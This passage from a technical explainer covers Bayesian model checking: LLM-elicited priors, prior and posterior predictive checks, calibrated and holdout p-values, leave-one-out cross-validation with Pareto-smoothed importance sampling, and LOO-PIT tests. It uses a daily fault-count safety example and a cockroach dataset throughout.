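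Asking a language model for a prior repeatedly doesn't help much either. Zou and Liu (2026) found in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from two companies. If the errors in 20 answers have a pairwise correlation of 0.95, averaging the answers reduces the typical error by about 2 per cent. *LLM-Prior* (2025) combines priors from several AI agents into one, and a common method for doing this treats them as independent evidence. With these 20 answers, that assumption would shrink the stated uncertainty by 78 per cent.

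Zou and Liu also tested whether these priors improve predictions from only 20 data points. On 18 regression problems selected by a fixed rule, using the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the language model's prior means beat the best conventional prior on six, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent. They made predictions worse on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent, and made little difference on the other eight. Priors from language models therefore need checking like any others. It is safer to take only the centre of each prior from the language model and estimate the width from the data. In one test with deliberately unpredictable coefficients, this did about a quarter as much harm as using the model's own widths.

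### Does tuning the prior use the data twice?

ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide from the developers of a Python library for Bayesian analysis, says that simulations from the prior are compared with domain knowledge, "NOT observed data". This addresses the concern that an analyst who adjusts a prior until the simulations look right could be indirectly fitting it to the data. Schad and colleagues add that they want qualitatively reasonable priors, and that slightly different values would work as well.

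The answer holds if the analyst follows the rule, but she has often seen the data already. Gabry and colleagues plotted the pollution measurements before they chose priors, and their prior predictive plots show simulated values against observed ones. How much this matters depends on how closely the prior follows the data. Replacing normal(0, 10) with normal(0, 1) moves the estimated fault rate by only about 0.002. If the analyst instead used the posterior from the log as her prior and fitted the same log again, the standard deviation would fall from 0.074 to 0.052 without any new information. Schad and colleagues suggest registering the initial model and the summary statistics in advance. This also limits forking paths, which are analysis choices that would have been different with different data.

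### The expert's blind spots

A prior predictive check compares the model with what an expert can imagine, so it will miss anything that both the model and the expert leave out. *Against Arianism 3* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a textbook model of an experiment in which people pump up a balloon that may burst. Tighter priors brought the simulated number of pumps to a sensible average of 10. The analyst looked closer only because the new priors barely changed a Bayes factor, and she found that the model could not generate the experiment's data because it left out the possibility of bursting.

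An expert's confidence can make a safety claim unreliable. She may dismiss simulated disasters as absurd because she has never seen one, and the analyst may then tighten the prior until they disappear. For example, the site with three days of logs and 6 faults failed the specification because its probability was 0.00025 under the gamma(1, 1) prior. If a manager were sure that the rate was 2 faults a day, give or take 0.28, the analyst could use her belief to justify a gamma(50, 25) prior. The simulations would look realistic to her, and the probability would fall to 0.000075, which is within the limit. This prior carries as much weight as 25 extra days of logs that were never collected.

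## Does the fitted model reproduce the data?

A posterior predictive check compares simulations from the fitted model with the real data, rather than with an expert's expectations. If the fitted model seldom generates data like those observed, the model misses some feature of the data.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, set out the procedure in general form. The analyst chooses a test statistic T, which is a number computed from a dataset. For each posterior draw of the parameters, she simulates a replicated dataset y_rep of the same size as the real one and computes T for it. She then looks at where the real value T(y) falls among the simulated values. The share of simulated values at or above it estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

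p = Pr[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y] = ∫ Pr[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | θ] p(θ | y) dθ

A p-value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces a value as extreme as the observed one. The check takes little computation because the posterior draws already exist, and the same replicated datasets can be used for any number of statistics. For the fault log, 4,000 draws of the rate give 4,000 simulated years.

### The statistic decides the result

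Suppose the log comes from the negative binomial site and its 365 counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The Stan user guide lists means, standard deviations and quantiles among the features an analyst might check. Checking the mean, which has a p-value of about 0.49, is useless here because the fit guarantees a match.

The ratio of the variance to the mean is a much better check. It is 1 for a Poisson distribution at every rate, so fitting the rate cannot change it. In simulated logs of 365 days, the ratio centres on 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/364), or about 0.074, so hardly any of the 4,000 simulated logs would exceed 1.3. The real log has a ratio of 2, which is more than 13 standard deviations above 1.

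| Test statistic | Simulated from the fitted Poisson model | Typical of the negative binomial site | Does the check find the misfit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean faults per day | 2.00 ± 0.10 | 2.00 | No |
| Variance divided by mean | 1.00 ± 0.07 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Share of days with no faults | 0.136 ± 0.021 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Days with 10 or more faults | None in 98 per cent of logs | About 2 a year | In 88 per cent of years |

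The safety specification limits the quantity in the last row, but that quantity depends on days that are rare, and some years have none. The ratio is computed from every day in the log, so it reveals the problem far more reliably. An analyst should therefore check both the quantity she cares about and more common features that would be wrong for the same reason.

A statistic that reveals one model's misfit may not reveal the next model's. If the analyst switches to a negative binomial model with an adjustable variance, the fit will match the ratio automatically, just as the Poisson fit matched the mean. She then needs a statistic that the new model won't match automatically, such as the correlation between one day's count and the next. If the weather set a new fault rate each week, with the same mean and variance as before, that correlation would be about 0.43. In logs simulated from the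 negative binomial model, which treats days as independent, it would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

Gabry and colleagues recommend choosing statistics that are unrelated to the model's parameters. Their air pollution models assumed normally distributed noise, so they checked whether each model reproduced the data's skewness, or lopsidedness. The simplest model, which used one straight line for the whole world, did not reproduce it. A model that grouped countries by their measured pollution reproduced it best.

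### Discrepancies that depend on the parameters

Some useful measures of misfit compare the data with what the model expects at a particular parameter value. Gelman, Meng and Stern call such a measure a discrepancy, D(y; θ). A common example adds up the squared differences between observations and their expected values, each divided by the variance the model assumes:

X²(y; θ) = Σ [yᵢ − E(yᵢ | θ)]² / Var(yᵢ | θ)

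The analyst computes the discrepancy twice for each posterior draw, once for the real data and once for data simulated from that draw. The p-value is the share of draws for which the simulated discrepancy is at least as large as the real one. For the fault log, the real discrepancy is around 730 and the simulated ones are 365, give or take 30.

A brain scan motivated the method. The scanner counted gamma rays in 22,464 detector bins, and the model treated the counts as Poisson and required every part of the image to be non-negative. The best-fitting image had a discrepancy of about 30,000, while Poisson noise could explain at most about 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. An improved model with a discrepancy of 20,000 would have been harder to judge. Fitting an entire image should reduce the discrepancy well below the number of bins, but the non-negativity constraint makes it hard to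 work out by how much. Simulating datasets from the fitted model gives the expected range of discrepancies without a formula.

These checks can fail to flag a misfit when a model has many parameters. Gelman, Meng and Stern give the example of a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 observations, whose best fit has a discrepancy of 80. Under the classical test, the expected discrepancy is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so 80 is a clear misfit. Under the posterior predictive check, the expected discrepancy is also 50, but the standard deviation is 30, so 80 is not surprising. Gelman, Meng and Stern suggest that a misfit of this size may not harm practical conclusions. That depends on which conclusions are drawn, and a safety case would need separate evidence that the misfit does not harm its own.

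### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Fitting pulls the simulations towards the real data, so p-values tend to bunch around one half even when the model is correct. An ordinary p-value for a correct model would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 5 per cent of the time it would fall below 0.05.

Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, worked out the size of this effect for large samples. For a correct model, the p-value behaves like 1 − Φ(Q), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and Q is normal with mean 0 and variance

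(σ² − Ω) / (σ² + Ω)

Here σ² measures how much the test statistic varies from one dataset to another, and Ω is the part of that variation that the fitted parameters absorb. If Ω is zero, as it is for the variance-to-mean ratio in the fault log, Q has variance 1 and the p-value is uniform. For the mean, Ω equals σ² and the p-value is always close to one half.

Most statistics fall in between. For the share of days with no faults, the variance of Q is about 0.52, so a check that rejects the model when p is below 0.05 would reject a correct Poisson model only about 1.1 per cent of the time. The check would also detect real problems less often. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small departure from the model, it needs about 57 per cent more data than a check with uniform p-values.

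With few observations the loss can be severe. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) considers a model in which four observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance. The test statistic is the distance of their average from 0. If the average is far from 0, the fitted variance is larger, so the simulated averages spread out as well. The p-value never falls below 0.12, however far the average is from 0.

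Robins and colleagues compare an uncalibrated p-value to a temperature without a scale, since 30 degrees is hot in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit. In one of their regression examples, a p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable for one choice of statistic but strong evidence against the model for another.

### Is the check a test or a display?

Andrew Gelman has long argued that this criticism misunderstands the purpose of the check. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013), he says that a p-value of 0.4 can be interpreted directly as a 40 per cent chance, if we believe the model, that a replicated dataset will have a larger T than the real one. He wants checks to reveal systematic differences between the data and the fitted model, and does not want them to reject a false model whose predictions fit the data.

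Gelman's first example has a single observation of 500, normally distributed around an unknown mean with standard deviation 1. The prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, so the observation is about five standard deviations from what the prior predicts. The posterior is still fine because it centres on 499.95. The posterior predictive p-value for the observation is 0.486, while a version calibrated against the prior is 0.0000003. Gelman prefers the first p-value because the bad prior has almost no effect on the posterior.

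In Gelman's second example, by contrast, a dataset should have 1,000 values, but 990 are missing and the model fills them in. A check on the skewness of all 1,000 values will almost never fail, even if the 10 real values are badly skewed, because the model generated nearly all the data. Gelman therefore advises against using discrepancy measures that depend heavily on parameters or filled-in values.

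The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the p-value. Gelman (2014) asks in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* whether the goal is to reject models at a specified rate or to explore how they fail. An analyst who wants to improve a model can reasonably choose the second goal and look at graphs. But anyone who bases a safety argument on a model passing the check needs to know how often bad models pass, as Mayo requires, and Gelman's defence does not provide that rate.

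### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to calibrate the p-value by simulating many datasets from the fitted model, repeating the whole check on each, and seeing how unusual the original p-value is among the results. With 1,000 simulated datasets, this can require 1,000 more fits. Robins and colleagues also describe approximations that need less computation, and ways to adjust the statistic itself. For example, the analyst can subtract the share of fault-free days expected at the fitted rate from the actual share. At the negative binomial site, this difference is typically 7.7 standard deviations from zero, while the unadjusted share is 5.6 standard deviations from the model's prediction.

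Calibrating a p-value does not help if the test statistic carries no information about the misfit. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2024) fits a normal model to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that sample averages do not converge. With the mean as the statistic, the ordinary p-value stays near one half, and two calibrated versions give uniform p-values, as they would for normal data.

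Bayarri and Berger instead remove the test statistic's contribution from the posterior before simulating. If t is the observed value of the statistic, their partial posterior is

p(θ | y without t) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(t | θ)

In the example with four observations, this check gives the same p-value as the classical t-test, and that p-value goes to zero as the evidence against the model grows. However, the analyst needs the probability of t at every parameter value and has to redo the calculation for each statistic. Removing t can also leave no information about the parameters. In the fault model, the total number of faults contains all the information in the log about the rate, so the partial posterior for that statistic is the prior, and the check gives the prior predictive p-value of 0.14.

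A holdout predictive check avoids double use by splitting the data. The analyst fits the model to one part, y_obs, and compares its simulations with the other part, y_new:

p = Pr[T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new]

Moran and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions and for approximately normal statistics, this p-value is uniformly distributed in large samples when the model is correct. In the Cauchy example, the holdout check rejects the normal model with probability approaching 1, because the averages of the two parts differ far more than expected under the model.

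Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same method and found that a single split may miss the misfit, even with unlimited data, when the model can match the average value of the statistic. By their formula, a holdout check on the mean of the fault counts would reject the Poisson model only about 17 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, no matter how long the log is. At a site with exactly 2 faults every day, the check would never reject the Poisson model, although that model is badly wrong there too. Li and Huggins therefore also propose a divided check, which combines p-values from several splits. It becomes more powerful as the dataset grows, while the single split works better when the dataset is small or the model's errors are large.

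Splitting also leaves less data for each task. If the analyst holds out half of the fault log, there is a 34 per cent chance that this half contains no day with 10 or more faults, compared with 12 per cent for the full year. The p-value also depends on the split, and some statistics need the whole dataset. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) focuses instead on leaving out one observation at a time, which keeps nearly all the data for fitting. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) tests quantities that are independent and uniform if the model is correct. Its p-values are then uniform at any sample size, apart from errors in computing the posterior.

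### An overfitted model that passes

Moran and colleagues use an experiment with ridge regression, a linear model whose prior pulls the coefficients towards zero, to show what double use of the data can hide. They simulated 50 observations that depended on 100 coefficients, five of which were 3.5 and the rest drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the fitted model, each coefficient had a normal prior with mean 0 and variance c. A small c keeps the coefficients close to zero, while a large c lets the model fit the noise in the data.

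With the X² discrepancy, neither the ordinary nor the holdout check rejected the model when c was small. When c was large, the estimated coefficients were far from the true ones. The holdout p-values fell to nearly zero, but the ordinary p-values stayed close to one half. The two calibrated versions of the ordinary check did not reject the model either. A prior predictive check rejected it, but only at larger values of c than the holdout check did.

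With more coefficients than observations, a model can closely fit every point it was trained on and still predict new points badly. Strictly speaking, this model was not misspecified, since the true coefficients were among its possible settings and it described the noise correctly. It failed because the prior was too loose for so little data. A failed holdout check therefore shows that the model predicts badly, but not that its likelihood is wrong. Moran and colleagues found the same pattern with a model that sorts the words of *New York Times* articles into topics, and the ordinary check again missed the overfitting.

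### A plot that misleads

Gelman, Meng and Stern recommend plotting the comparison whenever possible, because a plot can show where a model fails. They modelled death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the rate rises with age at an increasing pace. Two versions of the X² check gave p-values of 10 and 6.3 per cent. From a plot of simulated and real death rates, they could also see that the misfit was worst at the older ages, which they could not have learned from either p-value.

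Plots can also fail to reveal a model's flaws. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a study of cockroaches in city apartments. The models predict whether any roaches will be found in an apartment, and the simplest one gives every apartment the same probability. A bar chart compares the observed numbers of apartments with and without roaches to the numbers this model predicts, and the two match perfectly. As with the mean of the fault log, the chart checks the quantity the model was fitted to match, because the model's only parameter is the overall proportion. A more detailed model also matches, so the chart cannot show which is better.

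A calibration plot is much more informative. It compares the predicted probabilities with how often roaches were found. The plot shows that the simplest model gets the overall probability right but does not distinguish between apartments, and that the more detailed model is underconfident when it predicts no roaches. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a version of this plot that doesn't require sorting predictions into arbitrary groups.

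They also warn against drawing smooth curves through data that are not smooth. The number of roaches caught, for example, is often zero, and the default curve in a popular plotting package misrepresented the observed counts. For counts, they recommend a rootogram, which plots the frequency of each count on a square-root scale, with intervals for the model's predictions, so that rare values are easier to see. The Poisson model predicts about 1 day a year with exactly 7 faults, while the negative binomial site has about 6. That gap takes up about 5 per cent of the height of an ordinary chart tall enough for the most common counts, and about 13 per cent on a square-root scale.

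### What a pass means

Passing a posterior predictive check means that the analyst found no misfit in the features she examined, at this sample size.

A longer log makes small errors in the model easier to detect, and a very long one makes them almost impossible to miss. Gelman (2010) points out that with enough data he could reject any model he uses. A model may therefore fail a check because of an error too small to matter, or pass only because the log was too short to reveal an error.

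The second problem is worse for a safety claim. A site could still have a mean of 2 faults a day but a variance of only 2.2, giving a ratio of 1.1. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, the probability of 10 or more faults in a day is about 0.00015, which is above the limit of 1 in 10,000. Yet about 60 per cent of year-long logs from this site would pass a check on the ratio at the 5 per cent level, even though the ratio is the best statistic in the table. The analyst would need nearly seven years of logs to detect such a site 95 per cent of the time.

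## What does leave-one-out cross-validation reveal about a wrong model?

Leave-one-out cross-validation tests a model by predicting each observation from all the others. With the fault log, the analyst removes one day, fits the model to the remaining 364, records the probability the fitted model gives to the removed day's count, and repeats this for every day.

### The log score and elpd

The usual measure of a prediction is its log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome. On a day without faults, the Poisson model with rate 2 scores log 0.135, or −2.00, and the negative binomial distribution scores log 0.25, or −1.39. Higher scores are better, and on average no forecast scores higher than the true distribution.

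Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, use the log score to define the expected log predictive density, or elpd. It is the total score that a fitted model would get, on average, on a new dataset of the same size:

elpd = Σᵢ ∫ pₜ(ỹᵢ) log p(ỹᵢ | y) dỹᵢ

Here pₜ is the true distribution, and for counts the integral is a sum. At the negative binomial site, the true distribution scores 0.135 nats (natural-log units) more per day than the best Poisson model, or about 49 nats more over the year. The daily difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D*, which cancels out of the posterior. Cross-validation can recover it, but only as the difference between two models' scores.

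| Faults in the day | Days per year | Advantage of the negative binomial, in nats per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | +56.0 |
| 1 to 4 | 234 | −53.2 |
| 5 or more | 40 | +46.6 |
| All days | 365 | +49.4 |

The true distribution scores worse than the Poisson on nearly two thirds of days because it gives less probability to ordinary counts, but it more than makes up for this on quiet days and bad ones.

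An analyst can't tell from a single elpd value whether a model is good. Over a year, the Poisson model's elpd is about −735 and the best possible value is −686, but she knows only the first number. At a noisier site, −735 could be the best possible score. Comparing it with a second model's elpd tells her only which of the two predicts better. The geometric model, for instance, predicts better than the Poisson but still greatly overstates the risk of a very bad day.

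### Leaving out every day with a single fit

The true distribution is unknown, so leave-one-out cross-validation replaces it with the observed data:

elpd_loo = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where y₋ᵢ is the dataset without observation i. Each prediction for the fault log rests on 364 other days, so a vague prior hardly affects the result. The change of prior that divided the Poisson model's marginal likelihood by about 8 leaves elpd_loo almost unchanged.

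Fitting the model 365 times would be slow for anything complicated. Fortunately, if the observations are independent given the parameters, the likelihood is a product with one factor per observation. Removing a day means dividing by its factor:

p(θ | y₋ᵢ) ∝ p(θ | y) / p(yᵢ | θ)

The analyst can therefore keep the draws from the full posterior and give draw θˢ the weight 1/p(yᵢ | θˢ). Draws that predicted the missing day badly now count for more. The weighted average of p(yᵢ | θˢ) over S draws simplifies to

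p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ 1 / [(1/S) Σₛ 1/p(yᵢ | θˢ)]

This technique, called importance sampling, fails when few draws from the full posterior fall where the leave-one-out posterior lies. In the extreme log, 730 faults occur on one day and none on the rest. Without that day, the posterior mean of the rate is about 0.003, but all 4,000 draws from the full posterior lie near 2. The lowest draw, at perhaps 1.75, would get nearly all the weight, so the estimated rate would be hundreds of times too high.

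Importance sampling can also be unreliable in less extreme cases, because the full posterior usually has thinner tails than the leave-one-out posterior. A few draws in the tail can then have enormous weights, and the variance of the weights can even be infinite. In the fault model, the variance is infinite only if one day has more than half of the year's faults. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, give an example with two exponential distributions whose spreads differ by a factor of three. The plain importance sampling estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

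An older remedy cuts off all weights above a limit, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. Pareto smoothing instead replaces the largest weights with typical values from a fitted curve. It relies on a theorem that the upper tail of most familiar distributions, above a high enough threshold, closely resembles a generalized Pareto distribution. The method has five steps for each observation left out:

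1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. With 4,000 draws, M is 190.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. Its density at a weight r above the threshold u is (1/σ)[1 + k(r − u)/σ]^(−1/k − 1), where σ sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail.
3. Replace the M weights, in order of size, with the values that the fitted distribution places at the fractions (z − ½)/M, for z from 1 to M.
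4. Reduce any weight that now exceeds the largest original weight to that value.
5. Issue a warning if k is too high.

The smoothed weights wᵢˢ then give the PSIS-LOO estimate, short for Pareto-smoothed importance sampling leave-one-out:

elpd_psis-loo = Σᵢ log [Σₛ wᵢˢ p(yᵢ | θˢ) / Σₛ wᵢˢ]

### Reading Pareto k

Pareto k indicates how reliable each observation's estimate is. If k is below ½, the weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly with more draws. If k is between ½ and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, so convergence is slower. If k is 1 or above, the mean doesn't exist either.

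The software once used fixed limits of 0.5 and 0.7. According to Stan's *loo 2.10.1* (2026), the release notes for its cross-validation package, the limit since 2024 has been

k < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

The limit on k is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. It stops rising there because bias dominates at higher values of k, however many draws there are.

A high k also means that the observation strongly influences the posterior, which can happen for several reasons. To tell them apart, the analyst can look at p_loo, the effective number of parameters. It is the model's log score on the data it was fitted to minus elpd_loo. For a well-behaved model, p_loo is no larger than the actual number of parameters.

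One or two high k values in an otherwise good fit suggest outliers or errors in the data. If many k values are high and the model has many parameters relative to the data, the model may simply be very flexible. Stan's *loo glossary* puts the threshold at roughly one parameter per five observations and warns that even the true model can then produce high k values. In that case, p_loo is usually below the number of parameters but still large. A p_loo above the number of parameters points to serious misspecification, as does one far below it when some k values are high.

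A wrong model can have low k values. At the negative binomial site, removing a day with 10 faults lowers the Poisson model's estimated rate only from 1.997 to 1.975, so k is close to zero. By a rough calculation, k would reach 0.7 only if a single day had 50 or more faults. The misfit does appear in p_loo, which is about 2 even though the model has only one parameter. For this model, p_loo is almost exactly the ratio of the variance to the mean, the same statistic that revealed the misfit in the posterior predictive check.

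### Cockroaches in 262 apartments

The cockroach data show how these diagnostics work together. Researchers counted the roaches caught in traps in 262 apartments, some of which had received pest control. The case study *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison* (Vehtari, 2017, revised 2026) predicts these counts from the earlier infestation, whether the apartment was treated, and whether the building was reserved for elderly residents. The numbers of high k values for the first two models come from another version, *Roaches cross-validation case study*.

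| Model | Parameters | p_loo | Observations with k above 0.7 | elpd relative to the negative binomial (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 4 | 274 | 15 | −4,596 (680) |
| Negative binomial | 5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisson with a separate intercept for each apartment | 267 | 165 | 202 | +275 (18.5) if the warnings are ignored |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 9 | 10.2 | 1 | +22.9 (6.9) |

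For the Poisson, negative binomial and zero-inflated models, Vehtari repaired the high k values with moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws to fit each leave-one-out posterior better. The p_loo and elpd figures for these models were computed after this repair. The Poisson model's p_loo was still almost 70 times its number of parameters. A posterior predictive plot had already shown that the real counts were far more spread out than the model allowed.

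This misspecification also made the posterior overconfident. Under the Poisson model, the posterior for the effect of elderly housing was clearly away from zero. But leaving out that predictor raised the estimated elpd by 14, with a standard error of 181, so cross-validation gave no support for including it. Under the negative binomial model, the posterior for the effect included values on both sides of zero.

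The model with a separate intercept for each apartment shows the danger of ignoring high k values. Each count largely determines its own intercept, and the importance weights cannot undo that influence, so the count in effect helps to predict itself. This produces the false gain of 275. When Vehtari instead used 10-fold cross-validation, which refits the model ten times and leaves out a tenth of the apartments each time, the gain fell to 1.4 with a standard error of 6.8. Averaging over each intercept numerically, without relying on the weights, removed all the warnings and gave a gain of 3.6 with a standard error of 7.6. WAIC, a related criterion that estimates elpd without importance weights, did even worse than PSIS-LOO, with a false gain of about 310.

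A clear difference in elpd can be irrelevant to a model's purpose. The zero-inflated model adds an extra source of zeros because the plain negative binomial slightly misjudged the chance of finding no roaches. It predicts better, but the two models give similar estimates of how much the treatment helps. Vehtari concludes that choosing the slightly worse model would probably not change a decision about pest control.

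### How certain is a difference?

Software usually reports a standard error with each elpd difference. If dᵢ is the difference between two models' log scores on observation i, the standard error is √n times the standard deviation of the dᵢ. For the fault log, the standard error is about 13, so the negative binomial would score 49 higher in a typical year, give or take 13.

Rare days have a large effect on both the expected difference and its standard error. About a quarter of the 49 nats comes from the roughly two days a year with 10 or more faults. In years without such a day, the expected difference falls to about 38 nats and the standard error to about 10, so the analyst would underestimate the difference and be too confident in the estimate.

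Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all models and datasets. The differences dᵢ are not independent, because each observation helps predict the others. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that the usual standard error, or the normal distribution based on it, is unreliable when the dataset is small, when the models make similar predictions, or when the models are misspecified and the data contain outliers. With similar models, the errors can remain skewed no matter how large the dataset is. Choosing the best of many models adds a further bias.

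Stan now flags comparisons with fewer than 100 observations and suggests doubling the standard error. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025), four models predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. The best model, which uses brain composition and body mass, beats a model with no predictors by 4.0, with a standard error of 2.4. The normal approximation gives it a 95 per cent chance of being better, but doubling the standard error lowers this to about 80 per cent.

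Outliers can also hide a real difference in predictive performance between models. Vehtari compares models of reaction times in 18 people who slept only three hours a night. Allowing each person to slow down at a different pace improved elpd by 12, with a standard error of 9.9. Two extreme observations caused much of the uncertainty. With a heavier-tailed distribution in place of the normal noise, the improvement was 45, with a standard error of 8.6. Sivula and colleagues therefore advise analysts to check and expand their models before comparing them by cross-validation.

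Stan also flags differences below 4 nats, which usually mean that the models predict about equally well. Such models can still support different safety conclusions. At the site with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.2, the true distribution beats the Poisson by only 0.0023 nats a day, or 0.84 a year, so the expected difference would take nearly five years to reach 4. Yet the site breaks the safety specification, while the Poisson model implies that it doesn't.

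### Where the observations fall

Leave-one-out predictions also allow a check that needs no second model. For each observation, the analyst computes the predicted probability of a value at or below the one observed:

uᵢ = Pr(ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

An observation's LOO-PIT value, named after the probability integral transform, is the probability that a model fitted without that observation gives to a result at or below the observed one. If the predictions are well calibrated, these values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Count data would give clumps of identical values, so the analyst instead picks a random point between the probability of a smaller count and the probability of a count at or below the observed one.

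With the Poisson model of the fault log, too many values lie at the two ends. The lowest 13.5 per cent of the range should contain 13.5 per cent of the days but contains 25 per cent, because the site has more fault-free days than the model predicts. The highest 5.3 per cent of the range contains 10.9 per cent of the days. This pattern also shows how the model is wrong, because it appears when the real counts vary more than the model predicts.

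Standard uniformity tests assume that the values are independent. Tesso and Vehtari prove that they are not, because any two leave-one-out predictions use nearly the same data. The dependence weakens with more data and grows with model complexity, so the ratio of p_loo to the number of observations is a good guide to its strength. For the fault log, that ratio is about 2/365, so standard tests are safe. In complex models, the dependence makes the values more uniform than independent ones would be, so the tests reject too rarely.

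Tesso and Vehtari measured the effect by fitting a flexible curve to data from 50 groups with 10 observations each. The model was adequate, so a test at the 5 per cent level should have rejected it in 5 per cent of 5,000 simulated datasets. With the most flexible curve, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected it in 0.2 per cent and the Anderson-Darling test in 0.4 per cent.

One way to handle dependence between the points is to compute a p-value pᵢ for each point, transform it into tan[(0.5 − pᵢ)π], and average the transformed values. Each transformed value has a Cauchy distribution if pᵢ is uniform. Even when the values are strongly correlated, the extreme tail of their average is close to that of a Cauchy distribution, so the average gives a valid overall p-value when that p-value is small.

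The three proposed tests differ in how they compute the individual p-values. POT-C sorts the LOO-PIT values and compares each with the range expected for its position. PRIT-C counts how many values fall below each of a series of points. PIET-C measures how close each value is to 0 or 1, which makes it sensitive to errors in the tails. In the experiment with the most flexible curve, PIET-C rejected the adequate model in 4.8 per cent of datasets, close to the target. POT-C and PRIT-C rejected it in only 0.6 and 0.1 per cent, so they remain conservative when the dependence is strong.

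Tesso and Vehtari then deliberately fitted wrong models. Their tests generally detected the error more often than existing alternatives did. The gain was largest for PIET-C when the data had heavier tails than the model, and the tests also did well for a Poisson model fitted to negative binomial counts. But the tests had almost no power when the data had lighter tails than the model. For a limit on rare bad days, missing lighter tails is less dangerous than missing heavier ones, because the model then overstates the probability of extremes. Tesso and Vehtari recommend POT-C as the default because it detects many kinds of misfit, and PIET-C for problems in the tails.

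Even a sensitive test can miss a flaw that matters for predictions. In the cockroach study, the LOO-PIT values looked good for both the plain and the zero-inflated negative binomial models. Only elpd and a calibration plot for the presence of roaches showed that the zero-inflated model was better. Uniform LOO-PIT values also don't mean that a model uses all the available information. If the fault rate changes every week, a negative binomial model that treats the days as independent can still produce uniform values, because it gets the overall distribution of daily counts right.

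### When the days are not independent

*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that cross-validation works best when the pieces of data are independent given the parameters. If they are not, leaving out one observation may test a much easier prediction than the one the analyst cares about.

Suppose again that the weather sets a new fault rate each week, and that the analyst's model includes this correctly. When she leaves out a Wednesday, the other six days of that week still show whether the rate was high or low. Her prediction for that Wednesday therefore has an average variance of about 2.3, compared with 4 for a day in a week that hasn't started. The leave-one-out score accurately measures how well the model fills in a missing entry, but it overstates how well the model will forecast next month's faults.

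Leave-group-out cross-validation removes all the data that share an unknown quantity, in this case a whole week, so its score reflects how well the model predicts new weeks. Similarly, if a world model has to work at new sites, we should test it by predicting each site from the others, because leaving out single days would only test it at sites already in its training data.

Leave-future-out cross-validation fits the model to the log up to a certain day, predicts what follows, then moves the cut-off forward and repeats. It suits forecasting when conditions carry over from one week to the next, because leave-one-out would use later days to help predict earlier ones. However, the early forecasts are based on little data. If the analyst starts after 60 days, her first predictions come from a model fitted to only eight complete weeks, and a poor score may reflect the short log rather than a fault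 in the model.

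## When the computation fails, is the model to blame?

The checks on fitted models described so far assume that Stan's draws represent the posterior. When they don't, Stan usually prints warnings, and many statisticians take these as a sign that the model is wrong too. In *The folk theorem of statistical computing*, Gelman (2008) offered a rule that had held in his experience: "When you have computational problems, often there's a problem with your model." The idea was already circulating in October 2007, when a blog chose the version discussed in *Provocative Corollary to Andrew Gelman's Folk Theorem* as its quote of the week.

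Gelman meant the folk theorem of statistical computing as advice about what to do first when computation fails. In *When MCMC fails* (Gelman, 2021), he objects to the habit of responding to warnings by running the sampler for longer, which postpones the debugging. Gelman and colleagues add that the rule does not always hold, because some good models are hard to fit. They also use "problem with your model" broadly, to include bugs in the code. *A little story of the Folk Theorem of Statistical Computing* (2016) describes a regression for counts that was nowhere near converging after 2,000 iterations because the program left out the constant term. A coding fault like this may not be evidence about whether the intended model suits the data.

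### How the sampler moves

Stan's main algorithm is a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which borrows its equations from mechanics. It treats the current parameter value as the position of a ball on a frictionless surface. The height of the surface is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, so probable values lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random momentum m, calculates its path, and proposes the end of the path as the next draw. Along an exact path, the total energy stays constant:

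H(θ, m) = −log p(θ | y) + m²/2

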